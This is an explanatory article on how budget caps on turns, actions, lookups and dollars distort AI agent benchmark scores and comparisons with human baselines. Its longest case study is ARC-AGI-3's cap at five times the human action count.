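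An automatic grader scored each player's final account of the story. People averaged between 68% and 75% depending on the type of puzzle, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 13 points behind. Without the human question counts, it is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from the cap. The 30-question limit put the models at a disadvantage only if people often needed more than 30 questions. In the one full game that Zhou and colleagues print, the model used all 30 questions, and the reply to the last one was "Unknown".

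Two other differences complicate this comparison, one that may hurt the models and one that may help them. The model that asks the questions also answers them, in a separate role, and Zhou and colleagues believe that its wrong answers sometimes mislead the questioner. Models also get a signal whenever a question touches on an important clue. Without the signal, one model's score on the newly written puzzles fell from 57.1% to 46.7%. It isn't clear from the description whether the human players received either the same faulty answers or the same hints.

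### Who takes part, and what they can see

People who choose to do a task differ from people recruited by a researcher. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a game in which players get from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. Models have 30 steps. The human figure comes from public statistics from The WikiGame Daily, a website where people play a new race each day for fun. Those players succeeded 98.5% of the time.

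That number comes from daily races that are easier than even the benchmark's easiest level, so comparing it with the best model's 29% completion rate on the hardest games would misleadingly suggest a huge human advantage. When Ziomek and colleagues gave the same races to GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all three models completed every one and took at least one fewer unnecessary step than people did on average. The benchmark has no human score for the hard games.

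The people on the website could also choose from every link on the page, whereas the benchmark shows models at most 50. If a page has more, the benchmark keeps the 50 that lead most directly to the target. Ziomek and colleagues call the human statistics a coarse reference, which seems right because people who enjoy the game and return to it are likely to be better at it than a random sample, and website statistics can't show how well others would do.

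The human players in *DiG-bench* also tended to like solving puzzles, according to Battleday and colleagues, who recruited them through personal contacts, professors and puzzle-solving communities. Recruiting this way was reasonable for checking that the games can be solved, but it would be a poor way to estimate how an average person does.

OSWorld and the office benchmark used human participants who didn't know the software. A novice has to spend part of any click or time budget finding the right menu, unlike an accountant who uses the program every day. The 61.2% on complex office tasks is therefore a beginners' score, a much lower bar than the performance of an employee the agent might replace.

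Kwa and colleagues at METR gave a handful of real problems from METR's own software to both the people who maintain it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another problem took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

Leaving out failed attempts makes the tasks look shorter than they are for contractors, but contractors take much longer than people who already know the code, so the two effects work against each other. A model with a two-hour horizon does tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, and some of those might take an insider ten minutes. The models' success rates in this small test fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so METR treats its horizons as a comparison with people who have little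 context.

### Giving up as a budget

A person who stops before the official limit in effect sets a lower one. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, but its bonuses for successful attempts gave them a reason to stop much earlier. METR offered the bonuses because it mainly wanted successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the bonuses encouraged people to guess quickly or to abandon a hard task for one where they could expect to earn more.

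Suppose a contractor has spent three hours on a task and thinks there is a 20% chance of finishing it in the next two. Another two-hour task pays the same bonus and has an 80% chance of success. Anyone working for the money should switch, even though the official time limit is still five hours away. A researcher who sees only that the attempt failed can't tell whether the task was too hard for the contractor or just not worth more time.

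Kwa and colleagues show how much this could matter by calculating a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models. The result was about an hour and a half, though people with eight hours for each task might have been expected to have a horizon of around eight hours. It is also less than the 110 minutes the same paper reports for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because many failures seemed to come from the incentives, and they warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

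Fatigue is harder to measure because it builds up across tasks. If each of Zhou and colleagues' four players did all 400 puzzles at ten minutes per puzzle, each would have played for about 67 hours. Late in the series, a player might well settle for an incomplete story instead of asking another ten questions. But practice would help, since someone who has solved 300 of these puzzles knows the usual tricks. Neither fatigue nor practice affects a model that starts every puzzle with no memory of the earlier ones.

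Testers can reduce the guesswork by writing down the stopping rule, as ARC-AGI-3's testers did with their 20-minute prompt and 30-minute cutoff, and by recording when and why each person stopped. If the log separated "ran out of time" from "gave up after 40 minutes", readers could count quitters as failures, leave them out, or treat their times as lower bounds, and see how much the human score changes.

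## How does a cap change a score?

A score under a cap depends on how many tasks a system can do and on how quickly it does them. Let p be the chance that the system succeeds if nothing stops it, and let F(B) be the share of those successes that arrive within B turns. A run counts only if it succeeds and does so in time, so the measured score is

S(B) = p × F(B)

Suppose a system would eventually solve 80% of tasks but reaches only half of those solutions within 30 turns. With a 30-turn cap, it scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. As the budget grows, F(B) rises toward 1 and the score levels off at p, here 80%. Designers look for this plateau when they choose a cap.

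The formula assumes that a run scores zero if it hits the cap, and that until then the system works exactly as it would without a cap. Agents that are told their budget may work differently, and this matters a lot for how evaluators draw budget curves.

### Two agents and a human

In this invented example, a fast agent, a slow agent and a human attempt the same tasks. The fast agent gets all its successes by turn 20. The slow agent gets half of its successes by turn 30 and the rest by turn 100.

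| | Chance of ever succeeding (p) | Share of successes by turn 30 | Score at 30 turns | Score with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 0.60 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Slow agent | 0.80 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Human | 0.72 | 60% | 43% | 72% |

With 30 turns each, the fast agent comes first and the slow agent comes last. Without a cap, the two agents swap places. The human comes second both times.

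A benchmark that caps the agents at 30 turns but lets the human finish would report 60% for the fast agent, 40% for the slow agent and 72% for the human. The fast agent would trail the human by 12 points, although it leads by 17 when both have 30 turns. The slow agent would trail by 32 points, but it would have beaten the human by 8 if the evaluator had let it finish.

The 32-point gap is more misleading than the 12-point gap. The cap never stopped the fast agent on a run that would have succeeded, so 60% is its true p, and the 12-point gap correctly compares what it and the human can eventually do. That gap is wrong only as a comparison of what they can do in 30 turns, while the 32-point gap is wrong for both comparisons.

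### When the curves cross

Two systems swap places when their budget curves cross, which requires one to have the higher p and the other to be sufficiently faster. In the example, the slow agent draws level when 0.8 × F(B) = 0.6, which is when it has reached three-quarters of its successes. If its successes arrive at a steady rate between turns 30 and 100, that happens at about turn 83. A benchmark with a cap of 50 turns would rank the fast agent first, and one with a cap of 90 would rank the slow agent first. If one system had both the higher p and the faster successes, the budget could change the size of the gap but not the order.

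Computer scientists knew long before language models that a cutoff can change the result of a comparison. Any answer a Las Vegas algorithm returns is correct, but its run time varies because it makes random choices as it searches. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013) plots the share of runs finished against time for two such algorithms on the same problem. The curves cross, and the paper concludes that which algorithm looks better depends entirely on the cutoff time. It also warns that comparing average run times can lead to the wrong conclusion.

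The paper gives an example of an algorithm with a mean run time of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, which it describes as fairly typical of some kinds of search. If the run times follow an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are equal, 26% of runs finish within 30 seconds, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300. An algorithm that always succeeds eventually would therefore score 26% under a 30-second cap.

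In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two memory systems that agents use to look up past conversations and answer questions about them. The budget was the number of lookups, and the two systems' scores crossed as the budget changed. The comparison used a small model, Qwen3-8B, with 2,000 questions and 400 irrelevant conversations in the memory. HippoRAG effectively searches once before the agent answers, while LiCoMemory allows repeated searches.

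| Memory system | Correct within 2 lookups | Within 3 | Within 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| LiCoMemory | 52.2% | 53.6% | 63.1% | 63.1% |

HippoRAG has the lower p in the formula, but it gets all of its successes by the first lookup. LiCoMemory has a p of 0.631 and gets 83% of its successes within two lookups. Its curve passes HippoRAG's somewhere between three and five lookups. Both systems use the same model, but different models can also change rank for this reason, as they did when *EvidenceAgentBench* raised its message limit.

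### One score, different causes

A single capped score isn't enough to determine p and F(B) separately. A score of 40% could come from an agent that can do 40% of the tasks and finishes them all within the cap, or from one that can do 80% but finishes only half of them within the cap. Enough extra turns would double the second agent's score without changing the first's.

A cap can hide an agent's time to success, which *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines as the number of interactions the agent needs to complete a task. If an evaluator stops an agent after 30 interactions, before it succeeds, the evaluator learns only that the agent needed more than 30, if it could have succeeded at all. The paper tries to predict an upper bound on this number before each task starts. If the cap stops a run before it reaches the predicted bound, the evaluator can't check the prediction.

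*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots that run on AI models, distinguishes slowness from failure. The researchers record how long the robot takes to place each object. If time runs out during a placement, they record only that it takes longer than the time observed so far. If the robot fails outright, they treat the time as infinite. They don't count a timeout as a failure because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it" (the policy is the model that controls the robot). METR described the same approach for human attempts that end early.

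Most agent benchmarks don't go that far, but they can at least report how unsuccessful runs ended. Shao and colleagues divide them into wrong answers within the budget and runs that exceeded it. Two other memory systems, MemOS-text and MemOS-Tree, scored almost the same with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and a limit of two lookups (2.8% and 2.4%). The model exceeded the limit on 69% of questions with MemOS-text. With MemOS-Tree, it answered incorrectly within the limit on 93%, and raising the limit to six lookups added no correct answers.

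### Several attempts

Allowing more attempts also raises scores. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system with p = 0.3 fails five times in a row with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so it succeeds at least once with probability 0.83. A reader who compared this 83% with a one-attempt human score of 72% would think the system was ahead, although it is 42 points behind when both get one attempt.

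More attempts can also substitute for more turns per attempt. Suppose the fast agent in the earlier example has 100 turns and may start over every 20. If its five attempts are independent and each has a 0.6 probability of success, it succeeds 99% of the time, while the slow agent uses its 100 turns on a single attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. So "uncapped" can favor either agent, depending on whether it means one long attempt or as many short ones as will fit. The fast agent also needs a way to tell when it has succeeded, such as a test that its program must pass.

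The independence assumption usually fails, often badly, mainly because an average success rate hides differences between tasks. A system with an average p of 0.3 might solve three tasks in ten every time and the other seven never. Its score after five attempts is then still 30%, not the 83% expected under independence. If it instead solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest, its score after five attempts is 49%.

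The formula can be far off. Agent S3, a desktop agent, scored 62.6% on OSWorld in one run and 69.9% when it could keep the best of ten. Ten independent attempts at 62.6% would produce at least one success more than 99.9% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from picking the wrong run as the best, but much of it is probably because the same tasks kept failing.

Attempts can also be too similar to help. Shao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero for their Qwen agents. An agent with this setting would mostly repeat itself, so asking it the same question five times would add little. In *OfficeTown*, a benchmark of office work, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) caution that repeated attempts at a task aren't independent samples. A hundred runs each of ten tasks provide much less evidence about a model's general ability than one run each of a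 thousand tasks.

For people, the error tends to be in the opposite direction, because they learn from failing. Someone with a 30% chance of succeeding on the first attempt might have a 50% chance on the second after failing the first. Their chance of succeeding within two attempts is then 65%, compared with 51% if the second chance were also 30%.

### Tasks that cannot fit

A cap can also make success impossible. If the shortest solution to a puzzle takes 12 actions, nobody can solve it in 10. F(10) is zero for every player, and the score carries no information about p. In a benchmark where 20 of 100 tasks need more than 10 actions, a 10-action cap limits even a perfect player to 80%. The human score from uncapped attempts could be above 80%, and no agent could ever match it. (A cap of 10 turns is less strict, because some agents send several actions per turn.)

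The shortest solution is also a poor guide to what a newcomer needs, because finding it usually takes some exploration. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* uses a planning exercise with ten jobs. Completing them takes more than ten actions, because some jobs fail a set number of times before they succeed and others have to wait for a resource or another job. In the hard version, agents discover many of these rules only by trying. A DeepSeek agent with its full history averaged 17 attempts to carry out jobs and 22 lookups, and finished 8.3 of the ten jobs. If the cap were based on a solution that already includes the hidden rules, the score would depend more on luck.

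### Cutting the record or capping the run

An evaluator who wants the score at a lower budget can rerun the agents under a lower cap, or count only the successes in finished runs that came within that cap. Counting takes far less compute, because one set of runs gives the score at every lower budget. But the agents in those runs had the larger budget, and might have worked differently with a smaller one.

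Wei and colleagues drew their curves of score against turns from finished runs. OfficeTown has 406 tasks, such as reconciling a company's accounts in a spreadsheet, and agents had up to 48 turns. To find the score at 8, 16, 24, 32 or 48 turns, they gave each run zero until the turn on which it ended, and its final score from then on. GPT-6 Astra reached an average of 40 points within 16 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 within 18 and Kimi-K2.5 within 42. Forty points was less than half of Astra's final score of 88.4, but nearly all of Kimi's 40.4.

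A run earns credit only if the agent ends it within the budget. An agent might finish the spreadsheet on turn 12, spend six turns checking it, and end its run on turn 18. At a budget of 16 turns it scores zero, although an evaluator who stopped it at turn 16 and graded its files would have given it full marks. Wei and colleagues say that they neither graded intermediate work nor reran tasks with shorter budgets. Their curves show how soon agents end their runs, and probably understate what the agents could deliver under a real cap, at least at the lower budgets.

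Shao and colleagues come closer to measuring this error. They too normally count lookups after the fact, but they also had earlier runs in which LiCoMemory agents had a lower step limit. In those runs, the Qwen3-8B agent never made more than two lookups and answered 61.5% of questions correctly. The researchers then reran every question on which an agent had used exactly two lookups, this time with a limit of six steps.

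The Qwen3-8B agent's overall accuracy rose by less than two points, to 63.2%, but it now made more than two lookups on 38% of questions, and the share it answered correctly within two lookups fell to 52.8%. Cutting the longer runs off at two lookups therefore gives a score almost nine points lower than the same agent got when it was limited to two. The difference was under two points for Qwen3-32B and close to zero for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

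This casts some doubt on the crossing in the lookup table above. HippoRAG led 58.2% to 52.2% at two lookups, but the 52.2% comes from the longer runs. If LiCoMemory agents under a real limit score around 61%, they may be ahead at every budget from two lookups up. The figures aren't perfectly comparable because the 61.5% is an average over five memory sizes and the 58.2% is for the largest only. But LiCoMemory's score hardly varies with memory size, so the doubt seems justified.

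One explanation is that agents spend longer preparing when they have more time. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to forecast series such as electricity prices and daily service requests in New York. The agents could look up background information, make a forecast and then revise it. The study ran the same tasks with budgets of 6, 12 and 30 rounds, where a round is roughly a turn, and the harness tracked the rounds remaining.

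GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both made their first forecast later when they had more rounds. Astra also revised more, and its average number of forecast versions per task rose from 1.00 to 1.56. DeepSeek's average rose only from 1.02 to 1.13, so it used the extra rounds mostly for work before the first forecast. Qwen3.5-9B barely changed, and made a single early forecast whatever its budget.

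With a budget of 6 rounds, DeepSeek had a valid forecast in 360 of 410 runs. If Pan and colleagues had instead cut its 30-round runs at round 6, they would probably have found fewer valid forecasts, because DeepSeek would often still have been gathering information. Qwen's results would have been about the same either way. Cutting runs after the fact therefore penalizes models for adapting to their budget, which seems wrong.

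DeepSeek was somewhat less accurate with the shorter budget. Its average scaled error was 0.039 higher with 6 rounds than with 30 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.071), though most of the improvement came by 12 rounds. Whether a run produced a forecast at all depended more on how the harness handled the end of the run. When the researchers allowed one last decision without new information and repaired protocol errors, the number of 6-round runs that produced a forecast rose from 360 to 407.

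Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by not telling agents their budget, as the security-agent study *Beyond Success Rate* did with its dollar limits. The researchers replayed finished runs on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and counted a run as failed once it had cost more than $0.80:

| Model | Success if cut at $0.80 | Success in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
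| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Replaying DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs with a cap of $0.80 couldn't change its score, because the original runs were already capped at $0.75. The researchers point out that the zero therefore isn't evidence that the model can't use more money, even though the cap made a large difference for Opus. DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs cost about $0.57 on average, which suggests that many came close to the cap, whereas GPT-5.5's averaged $0.36 under a cap of $2.10.

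The same study includes a real test of a larger budget. On a set of 31 questions about a simulated company's security breach, DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% of the points with a cap of $2.10 per question and 73.9% in new runs with a cap of $4.20. This isn't quite conclusive, because the runs also had a 250-message limit. Eight of 93 runs reached that limit with the smaller budget, and 14 did with the larger one. The larger budget might have raised the score more if those runs hadn't run out of messages.

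### What the reasons for stopping reveal

If the harness records why each run ended, readers can put limits on p without reruns. Let c be the share of runs that the cap stopped, and suppose those runs scored zero. Anywhere from none to all of them could have succeeded without the cap, so p lies between S(B) and S(B) + c, provided that the agents would have worked the same way without it.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of coding agents, applies this reasoning to two models. The time limit stopped 12.6% of the larger model's runs on one set of tasks, so more time could add at most 12.6 points. For the smaller model, the time limit stopped only 0.3% of runs and a limit on tool calls stopped 1.2%, so making it faster would barely raise its score. The paper concludes that any substantial improvement has to come from better code.

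A small c therefore shows that the cap had little effect on the score, but a large c doesn't show a large effect, because most of the stopped runs might have failed without the cap too. In the study by Shao and colleagues, the Qwen3-235B agent with MemOS-Tree answered 26.6% of questions correctly within two lookups and went over the limit on another 57.4%, so p is at most 84%. With six lookups, it scored 37.8%.

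Evaluators also need to record which limit a run hit. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which compares ways of shortening an agent's conversation history, sorts unsuccessful runs by whether they ran out of time, ran out of steps or submitted something wrong. On a set of software repairs, some of these methods often made GLM run out of time, while others often made Devstral run out of steps. Doubling the step limit would help Devstral but not GLM, so the comparison between them would change for reasons unrelated to how well either model repairs software.

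*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* shows how such a record can change the interpretation of a result. In the planning exercise, the DeepSeek agent completed 83% of the jobs with its full history and 66% when the harness kept only the most recent tenth or so. The log records whether each run ended because every job was complete or because the 24 turns were used up. The turn limit ended 7 of every 10 runs with the full history and 8 or 9 of every 10 with a shortened one. The drop in completed jobs is therefore not enough to conclude that p had fallen and the agent could no longer plan.

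The tool calls also suggest that the agent lost time. Lookups rose from 22 per run to 63, while attempts to carry out jobs fell from 17 to 14, so the agent was using turns to look up facts missing from its shortened history. In a separate test with a history one-fifth as long, the researchers restored the facts that the agent could have looked up. Its total tool calls fell from 73 to 36, and the share of jobs it completed rose from 66% to 80%. Shortening the history had mainly slowed the agent, and because the cap was already limiting it, the delay left more jobs unfinished. The study tested only a 24-turn limit, so it's unclear how many of those jobs the agent would have finished with more turns.

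## What did ARC-AGI-3 show by stopping models at five times the human action count?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and accepts up to seven inputs: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Players have to work out what the inputs do and what counts as winning, and nothing on the screen changes until they act. Each game has at least six levels, which players take in order. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck, and later levels build on the rules of earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) has made 25 of the games public, tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" ones, and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

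ARC-AGI-3 uses action counts as its measure of how efficiently a newcomer learns. A player who quickly works out the rules needs fewer actions than one who tries everything.

### The limits on each side

The cap of five times the human action count applies to each level separately. People had no cap on actions, but they got one attempt at each game, with the 20-minute prompt and 30-minute cutoff described earlier.

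The time limits probably stopped few people. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes and the median failed attempt 5.9, so most people who failed had given up long before the 20-minute prompt. They had a reason to move on, because a session lasted 90 minutes and paid a $5 bonus for each game solved. Half an hour on one hard game would have used up a third of the session. (ARC Prize left out testers who raced through the games with little effort, and it didn't count a play of 30 actions or fewer as an attempt.)

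The idea of capping models dates from a six-game preview in the summer of 2025. The winning agent, StochasticGoose, learned by trial and error which inputs changed the screen. It used 255,964 actions and completed 18 levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). Some recordings grew to tens of gigabytes because agents looped through actions, so ARC Prize promised "caps and early exits". By the launch in March 2026, the stated reason for the cap was that a full test of one strong model could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

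### From actions to a score

The score for a level is the squared ratio of human to model actions, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%. A level that the model never finishes scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. In a five-level game, the last level carries a third of the weight, so a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

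At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among the people who had tried it, usually about ten people. ARC Prize has since replaced this with the upper median action count among the people who completed the level. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, this is the third-lowest count whether four or five people finish.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason. In at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blind could rule out the shortest solution, and with such a tight baseline, one unlucky choice could dominate the score. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% so that a strong player could make up for one weak level. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

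The new baseline makes no difference where only two people finished a level, because the second-best player is also the upper median. This happened on the last levels of two public games. In one of them, bp35, only 2 of 14 players completed all nine levels. In r11l, by contrast, all 10 players completed the game. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The baseline for a late level can therefore come from very few people, all of them among the game's more successful players.

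If the cap moved with the baseline, the change also allowed models more actions. Suppose four people finish a level in 20, 24, 40 and 60 actions. Five times the second-best count is 120 actions, and five times the upper median is 200. A model that needs 150 actions would have run out of actions under the old rule, but now it finishes, earns 7% for the level and goes on to the next. Rescoring an old run with the new baseline can't correct for this, because the log has no data on levels the model never reached.

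### Is the cap's effect negligible?

*ARC-AGI-3* says the cap may lower scores somewhat but describes the effect as negligible because of the squared penalty for extra actions. A model that finishes a level with exactly five times the human actions gets (1/5)², or 4%, of the credit for that level, and any slower model gets less. A model stopped at that point therefore loses less than 4% of the credit.

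Ending a run at the cap barely changes the score for the level on which the model stops, but it also removes any credit the model would have earned on later levels. Suppose a model playing a five-level game needs six times the human action count on level 2 and matches the human count on every other level. Without a cap, it loses nearly all the credit for level 2 and scores 87%. If its run ends at the cap, it gets credit only for level 1 and scores 6.7%.

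The loss depends on where the slow level comes:

| Level on which the model needs six times the human actions | Score without a cap | Score if the run ends at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 67.6% | 66.7% |

The designers' argument holds only for the last row. An early stop lowers the score even more in longer games. In a nine-level game such as bp35, the same trouble on level 2 would result in a score of 2.2% with the stop, instead of 95.7% without it.

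These figures assume that a model stopped on one level can't go on to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the rule only as cutting the agent off, but the levels come in sequence, and ARC Prize's developer documentation lists no command for skipping one. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page, when a model doesn't produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. In *Continual Harness*, an outside team (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) reads the rule the same way and ends the whole game when its agent exceeds five times the baseline on any level.

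The size of the loss in practice depends on how a model that was very slow on one level would have done on later levels. If it was slow because it never understood the game, it would have scored almost nothing on them anyway, and the designers would be right that the loss is small.

ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that models often beat level 1 without learning the rules. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 solved level 1 in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did. It kept the same idea in level 2 and never recovered.

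In ar25, Opus cleared level 1 and ended with a game score of 0.15%. A perfect first level in that eight-level game is worth 2.8%, so Opus must have used about 4.3 times the human action count, close to the cap of five. If the cap had stopped it on level 1, it would have lost only that 0.15%. On level 2, it found the new rule by step 227 but then drifted into theories about punching holes.

An agent with a much looser limit also gained little from it. Feng and colleagues ran two harnesses with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the public games. Their own harness had the five-times limit, plus limits of 5,000 actions and $100 per game. The other, Hermes, stopped only at 10,000 actions.

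| Harness | Levels completed | Average actions on completed levels, relative to the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Harness | 64 | 1.48 times | 20.54% |
| Hermes | 70 | 15.30 times | 8.25% |

Hermes completed six more levels but scored less than half as much. A level completed in 15.3 times the human action count earns about 0.4%. The harnesses differ in much more than their limits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap, but it does show that an agent can complete many levels and still score very little if it uses far more actions than humans do.

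Other agents start slowly and then improve, so the cap can stop them before they reach the levels they would do well on. On its best games, Continual Harness spent the first few levels exploring and cleared the later ones with nearly full scores. It stayed within five times the human baseline, but an agent that explored a little longer would exceed that limit.

StochasticGoose is a more extreme case. In the preview game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which cells responded and began to make progress. Level 1 of vc33 takes fewer than five actions, so the five-times rule would stop an agent before its 25th action, and StochasticGoose would have scored zero on the game.

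A cap proportional to the human action count allows the fewest actions on the short first levels, where a player still has to learn the controls. People often need few actions there because they guess well. An agent that guesses badly has few actions left to learn from its mistakes, even if it would have needed to learn the controls only once.

ARC Prize found that once the strongest models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected them to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. This finding could mean that the cap affects scores only a little or that it affects them a lot. If models mostly either solve levels at a human pace or don't solve them at all, they would solve few levels slowly enough for the cap to matter. But a model stopped just before it understands the game would lose a whole series of levels that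 it could have played at full credit.

The cap probably has little effect on the weakest models, which had little to gain from more actions, and no effect on models that never come near five times the human count. It could have a large effect on models in between. To find out, ARC Prize would have to report how many runs ended at the cap and on which levels, and let some of those runs continue.

### Does the cap still apply?

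It isn't clear whether the rule is still in force. ARC Prize's current scoring page, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* and *Official Testing Policy* describe how it scores and runs its tests, but none mentions a five-times limit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* treats the benchmark as having no hard limit on actions per level and sets its own limit of 1,500.

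A flat limit of 1,500 actions allows a different multiple of the human count from level to level, while a proportional limit keeps the multiple fixed. The flat limit is 2.6 times the longest human baseline in the public games (578 actions) and more than 16 times the baseline on a typical level (about 90).

The written rules may not be enough to establish where a model stopped. The testing policy caps any run on the semi-private games at $10,000, but every published run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on those games cost more than $17,000. The recordings that ARC Prize publishes of its test runs are a better guide.

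### From under 1% to 99.9%

All four models in the launch table scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. The Foundation's leaderboard that spring put GPT-5.4 first at 0.3%, ahead of Gemini and Opus at 0.2% each.

The new baseline can't explain why Gemini's score fell. The upper median is never lower than the second-best count, so rescoring the same runs could only raise a model's score or leave it unchanged. New runs or a correction to the old ones are more likely causes.

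Neither order is strong evidence about the models. Gemini's average of 0.37% over 55 games adds up to about 20% of the credit for one game. The first level of a six-level game, a tutorial, is worth 4.8% of that game's credit, so Gemini's score is equivalent to completing about four tutorial levels at human pace, and its lead over GPT-5.4 is equivalent to little more than one. ARC Prize also runs each model only once, so luck on one tutorial level could change the order.

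The five-times cap wasn't the main reason for these low scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 20.54% in Continual Harness under the same cap. That test used different games, from the public set, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of their difficulty. It describes them as easier than the private games in its technical report, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy. Even so, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold increase.

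Memory explains much more of the low score than the action cutoff does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 40 grids at most, while a typical level takes a person about 90 actions.

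OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. A model that loses the record of what it has tried will probably try it again, and each repetition lowers its efficiency and uses up part of its action cap. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from runs that no longer reached the cap, but OpenAI doesn't separate this effect from better play.

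Scores on the official leaderboard rose quickly during 2026. At the end of June the best was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort:

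| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The main thing it lacked in the Standard harness was therefore a way to keep track of its earlier work.

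At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human parity on the benchmark's measure. The human baseline counts only people who completed the level, which makes the comparison stricter than one with everyone who tried.

A cap at five times the baseline would hardly have affected those runs, but it could have affected many in the Standard harness. The score alone doesn't show how many of the 37 missing points Astra lost on levels where it was slow, levels it would never have solved, and levels it never got to try.

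In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 58.12% on the public games with a harness that let it write programs and a limit of 1,500 actions per level. The same model had scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's official test on the semi-private games. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) later got Claude Opus 5 through all 183 public levels in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human baselines combined. In their newest tests, four current models each average at least 98.68% however the harness divides the work, so the team now compares the models by actions and cost.

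These harnesses let the model write and run code, which the human testers couldn't, and some of the models came out after the public games. The public results are therefore weaker evidence than Astra's semi-private score that models can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people.

### The dispute over the metric

Most of the criticism at launch concerned the contrast between "100%" for people and "under 1%" for models, which measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people completed every game. The models' figure is a squared efficiency score, on which a typical person would not have scored 100%. One critic estimated that a typical tester who solved 60% of the levels with 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player would score 0.6/1.5², or about 27%. OpenAI later used the published recordings to estimate the average human tester's score at 48%.

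The gap at launch was smaller than the headline suggested, but a model at 0.37% was still far behind the average tester on either estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 38.3%, was about ten points behind the average tester, though readers who took 100% as the human score would have thought it was 62 points behind.

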